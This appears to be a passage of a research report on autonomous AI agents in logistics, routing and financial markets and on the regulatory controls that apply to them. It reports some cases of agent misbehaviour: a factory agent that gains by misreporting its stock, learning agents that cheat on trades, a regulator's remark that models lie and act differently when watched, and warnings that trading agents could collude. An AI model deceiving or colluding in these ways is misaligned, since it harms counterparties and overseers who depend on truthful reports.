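Comparisons with standard ordering rules are mixed. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, a fixed rule that followed recent demand produced no significant bullwhip effect, while two kinds of reinforcement-learning agent did. But *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes two projects in which decentralised learning agents outperformed traditional rules. Agents that keep orders steadier also don't always perform better. *Collaborating in a competitive world* (2025) describes a simulated chain in which agents with separate policies dampened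 the bullwhip effect and agents that shared one policy passed it on, but the agents with a shared policy performed better when demand was low.

Shared information helps only if it is accurate, and a firm may gain by lying. In *Sharing is caring*, Wang, Wang and Sobey (2026) trained a factory agent and a retailer agent separately and let the factory report its stock truthfully, report a random figure or say nothing. When demand was low, truthful reports helped both firms considerably. When demand was high, the factory earned 1,711 with random reports, 1,696 with silence and 1,693 with truthful reports. A gain of about 1% is too small to prove much, but it suggests that honest reporting won't always be in a supplier's interest.

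Human approval has been tested less. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026) ran 240 beer games, varying how often one agent was supposed to consult a person. More independence was associated with lower costs for the distributor and higher costs for the retailer, while the results for the wholesaler and factory were too noisy to interpret. But the simulated person approved every request, so the experiment couldn't show whether a real supervisor would have caught a bad order.

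### When every truck takes the short cut

Suppose two roads lead from a port to a warehouse. The main road always takes an hour. The short cut takes *x* hours when a share *x* of the trucks uses it, so it takes 30 minutes if half of them use it and an hour if they all do. The economist Arthur Pigou used an example like this a century ago.

The short cut never takes more than an hour, so no truck can arrive later by taking it. All the trucks therefore take it, and every journey takes an hour. If half of them stayed on the main road, their journeys would still take an hour, but the other half would need only 30 minutes. When a fraction *x* of the trucks takes the short cut, the average journey in hours is *x*² + (1 − *x*), which is lowest when *x* is one-half, at 0.75. This split doesn't last if each truck chooses for itself, because any truck on the main road could save almost half an hour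 by switching.

The price of anarchy here is 1/0.75, or 4/3. *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* (Roughgarden and Tardos, 2001) proves that it can't be higher on any network, however large, if each driver is a negligible part of the traffic and the travel time on each road is *ax* + *b*, where *x* is the traffic on that road and neither *a* nor *b* is negative. Under these conditions, selfish routing makes the average journey at most a third longer than it needs to be.

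But real roads tend to flow well until they are nearly full and then slow down sharply. If the short cut takes *x*¹⁰ hours instead, all the trucks still take it and need an hour. If about a fifth of them kept to the main road, the average would be only 0.28 hours, so the price of anarchy is about 3.5. It has no upper limit as the curve gets steeper. Even with straight-line travel times, the limit rises from 4/3 to about 2.6 if each load has to stay together on one route and some loads are a sizeable part of the traffic.

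Adding a road can make everyone's journey longer, a result called Braess's paradox. Suppose trucks can take either of two routes. Each route has one road that always takes an hour and one that takes *x* hours, where *x* is the fraction of trucks using it, and the two routes have these roads in opposite order. The trucks split evenly, and each journey takes 1.5 hours. Then the city builds a bridge between the midpoints that takes no time to cross, so a truck can use both *x* roads and avoid both one-hour roads. The first truck to do this needs only an hour. Soon every truck does it, both *x* roads take an hour, and every journey takes two hours, half an hour longer than without the bridge. No truck can do better by going back to its old route, since that would also take two hours.

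Navigation apps and fleet software change who makes these choices. *Fragmented Obedient Equilibria in Routing Games* (2026) cites several models in which competing platforms or planners each direct many vehicles. A company that controls a large share of the traffic has a reason to spread its trucks across different roads, because its own trucks suffer some of the delay they cause. If each company minimises its own trucks' total travel time on Pigou's two roads, a single company with all the trucks would send half down each road, and the average trip would take 45 minutes. Two equal companies would together send two-thirds of the trucks down the short cut, for an average of just under 47 minutes. With ten equal companies the average is 55 minutes, and it approaches an hour as the number of companies grows.

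Concentration therefore helps here, unlike in the markets described earlier, where a mistake by one dominant provider did more damage. But it helps only if the company tries to reduce its vehicles' total travel time. An app that finds each driver the fastest available route leads to the same result as drivers choosing selfishly, however many customers it has.

*Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games* (2024) explains that on some networks, a mix of selfish vehicles and vehicles that take account of the delay they cause others can produce more congestion than selfish vehicles alone. According to the paper, this doesn't happen on series-parallel networks, which include Pigou's two roads but not the Braess network with its bridge.

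Agents may also have to find out which roads are fast. Li and Duan (2025), in *To Analyze and Regulate Human-in-the-loop Learning for Congestion Games*, studied drivers who share what they learn about road conditions. Each driver prefers the road that currently looks best and leaves others to test the alternatives. A road that was slow last month may stay empty long after it has improved. Li and Duan proved that the price of anarchy can be arbitrarily large if future journeys matter almost as much as present ones. Controlling the information drivers receive could bring it below 2.

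The size of these losses in practice is hard to estimate. Toso and Frasca (2024), in *Selfish routing on transportation networks with supply and demand constraints*, think that the spread of real-time navigation makes models of selfish routing more suitable for today's traffic. They also note that the traditional models don't represent road traffic properly, and add limits on how many vehicles a road can carry at its current density. The 4/3 bound is therefore not a safe estimate for a real city.

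### Trading a place in the queue

Warehouses and ports have a similar problem when an unimportant job ties up a loading bay or crane that an urgent one needs. One solution is to let agents buy each other's places. *Decentralized scheduling through an adaptive, trading-based multi-agent system* (Kölle, Rietdorf and Schmid, 2022) tested this with computing jobs. In the main experiment, two learning agents competed for two processors. Long, unimportant jobs came up often, while short, important ones were rare. An agent could offer to pay the other for the use of a processor, and a simple automatic auctioneer handed out idle processors.

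The agents learned to trade, and important jobs finished significantly sooner than when only the auctioneer assigned the processors. Each agent was rewarded for its own jobs and trades, so no planner had to decide whose job should go first. The design included a form of communication, since agents saw an offer before accepting it. In earlier work without this step, agents learned to cheat by withdrawing their payment just as the other side delivered, and cooperation could then break down.

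The trades were useful partly because somebody had set sensible prices. In a later experiment, the agents set their own. When an agent kept the difference between a job's value and the price it paid, prices were high with two processors and clearly lower with four, as they should be. When paying more cost the agent nothing, prices rose to the maximum in both cases, so they no longer reflected whether processors were scarce. A company that lets an agent bid for trucks without subtracting the price from the agent's score could have the same problem. But two agents sharing two processors is a much simpler situation than a busy port, where traffic can also delay deliveries.

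### Stocks, contracts and time

All the failures of ordering agents in these studies happened in simulations, and the routing results come mainly from mathematical models. None of the studies documents a real supply chain that broke down because autonomous agents reacted to each other. The evidence is weaker than for financial markets, where regulators could reconstruct the 2010 crash almost trade by trade. The lack of documented cases doesn't show that logistics agents are safe, because companies rarely publish their orders and have little reason to publicise their mistakes.

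Several features of logistics probably dampen failures. A shop with three weeks of stock can wait if a delivery is late, while a fund that has reached its debt limit has to sell at once. Long-term contracts fix prices and volumes in advance, so a shipper with one doesn't need to compete for the last truck near the port. Weekly ordering gives people several days to notice that an agent has asked for 900 cases instead of 90. But the damage takes longer to undo. The E-mini recovered almost completely within about 20 minutes in 2010, but a factory that has brewed 200 cases for customers who wanted 100 has to store or scrap the rest.

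Agents could also weaken these protections. Stock costs money, so an agent told to cut costs may hold less of it. Faster decisions carry a less obvious risk, because ships still take just as long to arrive. Suppose *L* is 14 days, as in the first example. A planner who averages the last 35 days of sales has an *L*/*p* of 0.4, and the bound is still 2.12. An agent that checks sales every day and averages only the last five days has an *L*/*p* of 2.8, so the variance of its orders is at least 22 times that of sales. The agent can safely check sales every day as long as it bases its orders on an average over a much longer period.

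## What can regulators and exchanges do?

Most controls on trading programs followed a particular failure. American exchanges adopted market-wide pauses after the crash of October 1987, and pauses for single shares after the flash crash of 2010. These rules apply to an AI agent's orders just as they do to a person's, although nobody wrote them with AI in mind.

| Control | What sets it off | Failure it addresses |
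|---|---|---|
| Market-wide circuit breaker | A deep fall in the whole market within a day | Panic selling of everything at once |
| Limit Up-Limit Down | A sudden move in one share | Trades at absurd prices |
| Pre-trade risk limits | An order too large or too oddly priced for whoever sends it | Typing errors and runaway programs |
| Kill switch | A decision by the firm or exchange, or an automatic trigger | A faulty program that keeps trading |

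### How the pauses work

Throughout the day, American exchanges compare the S&P 500 with its previous close. If the index is down 7%, they all stop trading shares for 15 minutes, and trading in related futures and options stops too. Trading stops for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13%, and for the rest of the day if it reaches 20%. The 15-minute pauses don't apply from 3:25 p.m., 35 minutes before the close.

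In 2010 the first threshold for halting the market was a 10% fall in the Dow, and it had no effect after 2:30 p.m. At the low point of the flash crash, the S&P 500 was more than 8% below its previous close. Today's rule would therefore have stopped all share trading at about 2:45, probably in time to prevent most of the trades at one cent.

Limit Up-Limit Down, which began in 2013, applies to each share separately. The exchanges average the share's price over the last five minutes and forbid trades too far from that average. The limit is 5% either way for large companies and 10% for most others, with wider limits for very low-priced shares and for many shares near the close. Suppose a large company's average is $100. Nobody can sell below $95, so a sell order can't go through at one cent. If the lowest offer to sell drops to $95, trading in the share pauses on every exchange unless all the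 offers at that price are bought or cancelled within 15 seconds. The pause lasts at least five minutes, and trading restarts with an auction.

The limits move with the price, so a slow fall can happen without triggering them. A share that loses 1% a minute is only about 2.5% below its five-minute average, so it could lose 18% in 20 minutes without a pause. This is much like what happened in Wang and Saxena's simulation, where the false headline never triggered a pause.

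### Checks inside each firm

The SEC's Market Access Rule, adopted in November 2010, covers brokers that send orders to an exchange. Before sending an order, the broker's systems must reject it if it would take the customer over a preset credit limit, has a price or size that looks like a mistake, or seems to duplicate an earlier order. The broker has to control these checks itself and can't let a customer's program bypass them. Suppose a fund has a limit of $5 million and its agent turns "sell 10,000 shares" into "sell 10,000,000". At $50 a share, the order would be worth $500 million instead of $500,000, so the broker's systems would reject it.

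The rule was already in force when Knight Capital's faulty program ran in August 2012. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but no automatic control enforced it. Its systems had also sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened, and nobody acted on them. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in 2013.

EU rules that took effect in 2018 cover in more detail how firms build and run their programs. A firm must test a trading program away from the live market, partly to make sure it won't contribute to disorderly trading. The firm must then introduce the program cautiously, for example by capping its orders. Staff must monitor it in real time, with alerts arriving within five seconds of a problem. The firm also needs a kill switch that can cancel all its outstanding orders on every exchange at once. Britain kept these rules when it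 left the EU.

A kill switch stops new trades but leaves the firm with whatever the program has already bought. It also shuts off a program that others depend on just as it would one that is doing damage. When a market maker cancels all its offers in a falling market, sellers lose a buyer, whether the firm acted out of fear or, as often happened in 2010, its program hit a safety limit.

### Do pauses calm a market?

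The 7% pause took effect on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread.

| Date | Pause began | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −5.2% |

The index closed lower than it was at the pause on three of the four days, but its fall never reached 13%. Nobody can know where it would have closed without a pause. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the pauses had calmed the market and done no harm. The group's members run or use the system, so they are not neutral, but the markets did reopen in good order each time.

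The main objection to pauses is that traders who expect one may rush to sell before it starts. Economists call this the magnet effect. Suppose a fund has to raise cash today. Selling patiently would cost it 0.2% in price impact, and selling at once would cost 0.5%. But if a pause comes first, the fund expects to get 3% less afterwards. Selling at once is therefore better if the chance of a pause is above about 11%. Each fund that hurries pushes the index closer to the threshold, which gives the next fund more reason to hurry.

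*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, by Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing, shows that fully rational investors can produce this effect. Investors who have borrowed to buy shares can't sell during a pause, so they sell some beforehand.

The best-known real case is from China, where in January 2016 the exchanges introduced a pause after a 5% fall and an early close after a 7% fall. On 4 January, the first day of the new system, the fall reached 7% within about six minutes of trading resuming after the pause. On 7 January it took less than two minutes, and the regulator suspended the system that evening. Chinese shares kept falling for weeks, so investors had other reasons to sell, but a gap of only two percentage points between the pause and the close gave them a strong reason to sell immediately. The gap between the first two American thresholds is six points.

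The working group found no significant magnet effect in March 2020. But the table shows that three of the pauses began within six minutes of the opening, which weakens this finding because traders had hardly any time to rush to sell. Software agents could make the effect stronger, because a program can calculate exactly how far away the threshold is and sell in the last second before a pause.

Pauses in single shares can also do damage when there are many of them. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges paused trading almost 1,300 times in 471 shares and funds. Arbitrageurs can't easily keep a fund's price in line with the value of the shares it holds when some of those shares aren't trading. One large fund that tracks the S&P 500 briefly fell about 26%, while the index was down about 5%.

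On this evidence, a pause is most useful when it covers everything traders need to price an asset and the next threshold is far away. The 2016 pause in sterling futures did not meet the first condition, because the currency itself kept trading.

### Four hundred small orders

All the checks inside firms look for something unusual in the orders of one customer or one firm. They could miss a crash like the one in Wang and Saxena's simulated market, which 400 agents caused by selling after they read a false headline. None of the agents had more than $30,000 of shares to sell, which could easily be within its owner's limit. If the owners were spread evenly over ten brokers, each broker would see at most 40 of the orders. No program malfunctioned, and a test of any one agent would have shown only that it sells on bad news, which its owner might well want.

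The EU's testing duties wouldn't help much here. They apply to investment firms, not to a person who connects an agent to a retail broker. Even firms that test their programs thoroughly don't test them alongside their rivals' programs.

In a 2024 speech, Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, suggested that trading firms should test their AI models extensively against each other before using them (Kitco, 2024). EU exchanges already have to provide facilities where members can test their programs. Several firms could in principle connect to one of these at the same time without showing each other any code. They would see how their agents behave together that day, though an agent that keeps learning may behave differently a month later.

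### What supervisors said in 2026

Parliament's Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England of taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI in finance. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the charge on 1 April. Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, argued that firms had not yet adopted agents in a way that would pose a risk to the financial system as a whole. Hall had told the committee much the same in October 2025. He added that if the Bank saw a problem, it would tend to speak to the firms first and then to regulators (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*).

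The Bank's rules are "technology-agnostic", so they set out what a firm must achieve whatever software it uses. There is a good case for this. A mistaken order to sell ten million shares does the same damage whether it comes from a person, a simple program or a language model, and a rule about one kind of AI may be out of date within a year. Agents also still manage very little money. But the Bank supports its position partly with a 2022 consultation in which many respondents saw no regulatory barriers to using AI safely. That shows the rules don't get in firms' way, but not that they would stop a crash, which the firms that answered had little reason to discuss.

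Breeden also accepted that the risks were likely to increase, "potentially rapidly", and said the Bank was keeping its approach under review. The committee had asked for AI-specific stress tests, and Breeden replied by pointing to the Bank's work on AI scenarios and its simulations of herding among trading agents.

The committee also wanted the Treasury to name the major AI and cloud companies as critical third parties by the end of 2026, which would bring them under the regulators' oversight. The Treasury had named none by April. This regime deals with failures and disruptions in a supplier's service. It fits less well when a model runs without interruption but gives millions of customers the same bad advice, which was the danger from a dominant provider in Kohli's simulation.

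In *Agents of change*, a speech on 30 June in Sintra, Breeden (2026) asked whether the existing rules would be enough and said that regulators now also need to know whether the financial system can observe and contain what agents do. Breeden raised the possibility of guardrails like circuit breakers or kill switches, which would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Another idea was to build public policy goals into the agents' own objectives.

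Unlike a limit on each firm, a market-wide guardrail would match the scale of the problem. But a switch that stops everyone is just a circuit breaker, and stopping only AI agents requires exchanges to know which orders come from them. If AI agents had become a large share of the market makers, stopping them all would also leave the remaining sellers with almost nobody to buy from them. A switch that blocked agents' sales but allowed their purchases would avoid that, though agents that expected it would have a reason to sell early, just as traders do before a pause.

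Breeden thought that having a person approve every action was "unlikely to be realistic". The 400 agents in the simulation together made about 100 decisions a minute. If each decision took 30 seconds to check, a firm running all the agents would need 50 people doing nothing else. People also approve things without reading them. The Citigroup trader who entered the wrong order in 2022 dismissed a pop-up with 711 lines of warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling.

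Requiring small investors to approve trades would also spread their sales over hours instead of minutes, because they look at their phones at different times. This side effect may be more useful than the check itself. But customers who want speed will presumably turn approval off if their broker allows it, as Robinhood does.

A person can be responsible for an agent without approving each trade. According to a Chinese news report, Breeden said in answers to questions after the speech that a human must be responsible for an AI model, and compared models to teenagers who lie and behave differently when someone is watching. Responsibility gives the owner a reason to be careful, but it is hard to assign for a crash in which 400 owners each contributed an equal share of the selling. Legal rules made for human traders may not suit AI, as Goldstein pointed out at the same forum, and the problem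 of intent is one example.

In its November assessment, the Financial Policy Committee still considered the use of agents in systemically important functions to be limited. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the committee wanted safeguards to grow with the authority and independence that firms give their agents. It also accepted that harm could arise even when every agent does what its owner intended. On 11 November, two weeks before the assessment came out, Hall warned in a speech called *Principals and Agents* that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, according to Jakubowski's summary in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026).

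So the officials largely agree about the present. The open question is whether to prepare new controls before or after the risk becomes visible. Waiting carries little risk while agents hold so little, but in the simple feedback model described earlier, the danger can rise steeply as more agents arrive, which is a reason not to wait too long.

International work has so far concentrated on individual firms. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together regulators and central banks from the largest economies, has drawn up 12 practices for adopting AI responsibly. According to Business Quarter, the practices include management oversight, model governance, testing and incident management. A firm could do well in all four areas and still have agents that sell at the same moment as everyone else's. The Board's recommendations are not binding until national regulators adopt them.

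At the Jackson Hole conference of central bankers in August, the economist Markus Brunnermeier went further. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (2026), he argued that AI agents can learn how people think, while people may be unable to understand the agents or predict what they will do. One proposed remedy is to divide markets so that if agents crashed their part, people could go on trading in another. But the human part would need enough traders to work on an ordinary day, and it would be hard to check that those traders weren't taking instructions from an agent. A crash would also spread through prices, since anyone who can trade in both parts has a reason to buy in the cheaper one and sell in the other.

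### Registers, licences and shutoffs

Some researchers want regulators to know which programs are operating before anything goes wrong. *The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions* (Chiodo and Müller, 2025) examines programs that are harmless alone but cause trouble when they interact. In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon set their prices automatically, one at 0.9963 times the other's price and the other at 1.270589 times the first one's. The prices rose by about 27% each day, until a book about flies was listed at $23.7 million. If the programs had repriced ten times a second instead of once a day, a $20 price would have reached $2 million in under five seconds.

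Chiodo and Müller propose registering important systems, licensing the people or companies that develop or use them, and requiring automatic shutoffs.

An entry in the register would describe what a system is, who controls it, where it operates and how it behaves. Chiodo and Müller would require entries only for systems above some threshold of scale, impact and risk. They expect most companies to object strongly, because the description could reveal trade secrets. A regulator would then know that a large fund uses a certain agent to trade shares, but not what the agent holds today or how its orders correlate with those of other agents.

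The most useful entries for trading agents would probably be those Kohli's simulation suggests, such as the loss at which an agent starts to sell and how often it checks. If a regulator found that a million agents would all sell after a 15% loss, it could act before the loss happened. But those settings are close to what firms most want to keep secret, and customers can change them with a one-sentence instruction.

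Small companies could consult the register but wouldn't have to appear on it. This exemption spares them work and makes sense if the danger comes from one big system, but it misses any danger that comes from many small ones acting at once. None of Robinhood's 150,000 agentic accounts would come near a threshold for scale. To cover them, the register would have to list the broker, or the company that supplies the model, and count their customers' agents together.

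India's rules for small investors come closer to this than most. Under a framework that its securities regulator issued in February 2025, exchanges tag orders from retail investors' programs with an identifier and can stop all orders that carry a given identifier. Companies that sell such programs must enrol with an exchange. Investors who write their own programs need to register them only above a set rate, initially ten orders a second. The threshold is based on speed because the dangerous programs used to be the fast ones, and an AI agent that makes a decision every four minutes is far below it.

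A licence would require its holders to study safe development and pass a test, and they could lose it if their work caused harm. Chiodo and Müller call the cost relatively low but give no figure. The cost depends on who needs a licence. If every owner of an agentic account at Robinhood had to pay $100, the total would be $15 million, or 6% of all the money in those accounts. If only the developers needed licences, the cost would be trivial.

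Since 2017, people who design trading algorithms at American brokers have had to pass an exam and register with FINRA, the industry's own regulator. This requirement doesn't cover people who build general-purpose language models, who don't work for brokers and may never have thought about trading.

A **shutoff** would stop a program automatically when its trading suddenly became much faster, larger or more erratic than usual. A limit relative to the program's usual behaviour is more sensible than a fixed one, and it would probably have caught the fault at Knight. Chiodo and Müller suggest that a limit of $1 million a minute could have saved Knight, but that figure is far too low. Knight handled roughly a tenth of all trading in American shares, worth tens of millions of dollars a minute on a normal day, so the limit would have stopped it every morning.

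They support the whole package with some arithmetic. A group of *N* systems has *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs that could interact, so 400 agents form 79,800 pairs. If one safe system is enough to make a pair safe, making half of the agents safe would leave only the 19,900 pairs among the other 200, which deals with about three-quarters of the interactions. One was enough in the case of the booksellers, where the spiral ended when one of them turned off its program.

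When agents sell after the same headline, the effect depends on the total they sell, not on interactions between pairs of agents. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, cutting the number of DeepSeek agents from 400 to 200 removed three-quarters of the pairs but only 8% of the crashes after the headline. Controls on some of the agents may therefore achieve very little until they cover most of them.

### Where no regulator can step in

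On many crypto and freight markets, nobody has the power to impose any of this. Exchanges, brokers and developers could adopt some controls themselves:

- An exchange can set its own price limits, restrict how much customers borrow, and sell the holdings of customers who run short of collateral gradually instead of all at once.
- A broker can cap the size of agents' orders, freeze their trading after a steep fall, or let them read an account without trading, as Charles Schwab plans to do.
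- A developer can make agents check a second source before acting on news, and vary when they trade.
- A freight platform can refuse to let one shipper book three trucks for the same load.

CME built the five-second pause that stopped the fall in E-mini futures during the 2010 flash crash, and it didn't risk losing traders to a rival because E-minis trade nowhere else. A crypto exchange that limits customers to $5 of debt for each $1 of their own money can lose those who want to borrow most, and the large fees they pay, within minutes to a competitor that allows $20. The market is then no safer, because the same positions exist on another exchange. An exchange still has some reason to be careful, since it may have to cover the loss when a forced sale doesn't raise enough to repay a customer's debt.

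Brokers and developers have mixed incentives to restrain their agents. Suppose one broker freezes its customers' agents for ten minutes after a steep fall, and the others don't. If a hoax caused the fall, the first broker's customers keep shares that recover, while everyone else has sold near the bottom. If the news was true and the share is heading from $100 to $80, the first broker's customers are stuck while the rest sell at $95. Customers will remember the second case, and a broker that advertises faster agents can win them over. Freezes that turn out to be unnecessary make this worse. Varying when agents trade has the same drawback, because some agents have to trade last.

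A decentralised exchange may have no company to persuade. Its developers could write a pause into the code, but someone would have to control it, and many users chose the exchange to avoid that kind of control. Regulators would have to act where agents deal with supervised firms. *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on the Bank of England staff blog Bank Underground, lists several options for digital wallets that agents control, including compulsory registration, caps on the number or value of payments, flags for unusual activity, and powers to cut agents off in high-risk situations. Regulators could later relax these controls if the fears proved exaggerated.

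Anyone can create a new crypto wallet in seconds without giving a name, so registration can't be complete. But most trading in crypto uses tokens pegged to the dollar, and the companies behind the largest of these can freeze the tokens in any wallet. That gives regulators a way to stop a particular agent once they have identified it. Freezing wallets wouldn't help in a crash caused by thousands of agents, each with a small wallet and an owner who has done nothing wrong.

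## Can market rules make self-interested agents behave well without a supervisor?

Pauses and kill switches stop trading after something has gone wrong. Mechanism design, a branch of economics, looks for rules that lead self-interested agents to a good collective result. In one classic design, shippers submit sealed bids for a truck, and the highest bidder gets it but pays the second-highest bid. An agent whose owner values the truck at $1,200 can do no better than to bid $1,200. A lower bid wouldn't reduce the price if it won, and it might lose the truck when the next-highest bid was $1,000 and the owner would have paid only that. A self-interested agent therefore gains nothing by hiding how much its owner would pay.

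Good rules remove the need to watch and judge each agent's choices, but somebody still has to set and enforce them. For example, an auctioneer who can see the bids could add a false one of $1,199, and the owner would then pay $199 too much.

### The race for speed

Exchanges normally process orders one at a time, as they arrive. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, call this a flaw in market design, because it rewards firms for reacting to public news a few thousandths of a second faster than their rivals.

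Suppose a market maker offers shares in SPY, the fund that tracks the S&P 500, at $110.01. The E-mini jumps in Chicago, so SPY is now worth $110.10. The market maker sends a message to cancel its offer, while nine other firms send orders to buy at the old price. If all ten are equally fast, the market maker's message arrives first one time in ten. The other nine times, it sells for 9 cents less than the fund is worth, to a firm that knew no more than it did. Traders call this sniping. To cover the losses, market makers leave a wider gap between their buying and selling prices and offer fewer shares, so ordinary investors pay more to trade.

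Entering the race is expensive. In 2010 Spread Networks finished a cable between New York and Chicago that cost an estimated $300 million and cut the round trip for a message from 16 milliseconds to 13. Microwave links later cut it to 8.5 milliseconds, which made the cable obsolete. Firms face another Prisoner's Dilemma here, because a firm that doesn't pay for the latest technology loses the races, but none of them is ahead once they have all paid.

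Budish and colleagues found that the prices of the E-mini and SPY move almost perfectly together over an hour or even a minute, but hardly move together over a few milliseconds. In 2011, the median correlation between their price changes was about 0.1 over ten milliseconds and 0.008 over one millisecond. Whenever one price moves first, the fastest firm can buy the cheaper of the two and sell the more expensive one. In a 2013 draft, the economists counted about a thousand such opportunities a day, worth around $75 million a year. Competition made the firms faster but didn't remove the price gaps. Between 2005 and 2011, the duration of a typical opportunity fell from 97 milliseconds to 7, while the typical profit stayed at about 0.08 index points, or $4 per E-mini contract.

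Their remedy is the frequent batch auction. The exchange collects sealed orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second. It then finds the price at which the most shares can trade and carries out every trade at that price. Orders that don't trade can wait for the next auction.

In the SPY example, the market maker now has until the end of the interval to cancel its offer. A rival that is 3 milliseconds faster benefits only if the news arrives in the last few milliseconds, which happens about 3% of the time. Even then, the nine firms have to outbid each other for the shares, so the price rises to almost $110.10 and the market maker loses very little.

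### Why exchanges haven't adopted it

According to Citadel Securities' *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022), 19 of the world's 20 largest markets traded continuously before 23 March 2020. On that day the exception, the Taiwan Stock Exchange, switched from auctions every five seconds to continuous trading. The Taipei Times (2020) reported that the exchange expected continuous trading to be more efficient and to show traders more information before they traded.

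Taiwan's switch to continuous trading is a rare test of the theory, though it came in the middle of the pandemic sell-off. Effective spreads, which measure what investors actually pay to trade, rose sharply on the day of the switch and then settled at the higher level, as Budish and colleagues would predict. Citadel Securities, a large market maker with an obvious interest in the answer, interprets the switch the opposite way. In the World Federation of Exchanges' *Why Do Most Markets Trade Continuously Rather Than in Auctions?*, it associates continuous trading with lower spreads and more stable prices. A jump on the exact day of the switch is hard to attribute to the pandemic alone, but evidence from one exchange in one extraordinary month isn't conclusive.

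Citadel Securities also objects that a trader who spots a wrong price has to wait for the next auction to correct it. This objection is stronger against Taiwan's five-second interval between auctions than against an interval of a tenth of a second.

A more serious obstacle is that the same American share trades on many exchanges. If only one of them holds auctions, prices elsewhere can move while its orders wait. Traders who want to be sure of trading immediately will go to the others. If two exchanges hold auctions at slightly different moments, a fast firm can see the first result and trade on it in the second auction. The design would work best if every exchange adopted it at once and used the same clock, which would probably take a regulator.

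Stock exchanges have little reason to end the race for speed by themselves, because they would give up part of their income. They now earn their money from data and speed rather than trading fees, as Budish explained in a talk summarised in a16z crypto's *High-frequency trading and the design of financial markets*.

### Batching and crashes

Budish and colleagues expect batching to make small flash crashes less likely, because market makers who don't fear sniping will offer more shares. Programmers would also have less reason to leave out safety checks to save time. But both benefits are side effects of a design meant to stop the speed race.

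Jagannathan (2019), in *On Frequent Batch Auctions for Stocks*, took every order for one large Indian company's shares from April to June 2006 and worked out what prices would have been if the exchange had matched the same orders in auctions. The shares crashed twice in that period, and each time the price fell by more than 3% and recovered within 15 minutes. With an auction every second, prices would have been almost the same as the real ones, even in the minutes before the exchange halted trading on 22 May. The crashes would have been much milder with an auction every minute.

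A small example of his helps to explain why waiting can help. Four orders arrive close together:

- sell 100 shares at $100 or more
- sell 500 shares at $200 or more
- buy 100 shares at up to $100
- buy 500 shares at up to $200

In an auction with four orders, two at $100 and two at $200, 500 shares change hands at $200 and one buyer is left waiting at $100. In continuous trading, the result depends on the sequence in which the orders arrive. In 16 of the 24 possible sequences, the $100 orders trade with each other, as do the $200 orders, and the order book is left empty. If a panicking seller then offers a share at any price down to $1, and the only new buyer bids $1, the price falls to $1. After the auction, the same seller would have received $100 from the buyer still waiting.

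This works only if buyers and sellers arrive within the same interval. In the simulation by Paulin and his colleagues described earlier, value-based buyers looked at the market once a minute on average. Nearly two-thirds would look at least once before a one-minute auction closed, but only about one in 600 would look during any given tenth of a second. An interval short enough to go unnoticed on a normal day is therefore too short to bring in many more buyers during a crash. Slower auctions might bring them in, but they are a different proposal and would delay anyone who needs to trade immediately.

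Jagannathan's replay also assumes that traders would have sent the same orders under the new rules. Some would have changed them. One-minute auctions would have left traders who normally buy and resell within the day holding several times as much stock at the close, relative to what they traded. If these traders stayed away, the auctions would have fewer buyers.

Batching makes staying less dangerous for a market maker, but it doesn't stop one from leaving either. In the second market-maker game, where fear is the only motive for withdrawing, a market maker that stays alone loses 2. If half of that loss came from sniping and batching removed it, a market maker would stay if it thought the other was more than 50% likely to stay, rather than more than 67%. In the first game, where withdrawing alone earns 3, it would still withdraw.

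### Owning part of a rival's profit

Agents that own a share of each other's rewards have a direct reason to cooperate. In the first game, each market maker could own half of the other's payoff. If one withdraws alone, it makes 3 and the other loses 2 before sharing. Their combined payoff is 1, so each ends up with 0.5.

| | The other stays | The other withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 2 | 0.5 |
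| Withdraw | 0.5 | 0 |

If two market makers each own half of the other's payoff, each does better by staying in the market whatever the other does, but a smaller share would be enough. With a share *s*, a market maker that withdraws alone gets 3 − 5*s*, compared with 2 if both stay. One that stays alone gets 5*s* − 2, compared with 0 if both withdraw. Below 20%, withdrawing is still better whatever the other does. Between 20% and 40%, staying together is an equilibrium, but both may still withdraw for fear that the other will. Above 40%, staying is always better.

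Kölle and colleagues tested reward shares in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that their independent learners had failed to solve. When the researchers split all rewards equally, the agents learned to cooperate. When each agent could choose in every round whether to share, and sharing took effect only if both agreed, both kept their own rewards and defected. They did learn to cooperate when they could trade shares that lasted until both agreed to trade them back, but they learned slowly and drifted towards defection first. When they could trade in steps of 10%, holding about 60% of the other's reward seemed to be enough to stop them from defecting. By the arithmetic above, any share over a third should have been enough.

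In a second test, the clean-up game, agents earn a point for each apple they pick, but apples stop growing if nobody clears the waste from a river on the far side of the map. Clearing waste earns nothing. When two agents kept their own rewards, they picked hardly any apples. When they shared rewards equally, the agent that started near the river cleaned it and the other picked apples. They divided the work the same way when they agreed on shares before each game. Each asked to keep a percentage of its rewards, and the larger percentage applied to both, so either could have refused to share. Neither could change its choice during the game, which may be why this succeeded where choosing each round had failed. Kölle and colleagues weren't sure that the arrangement was stable.

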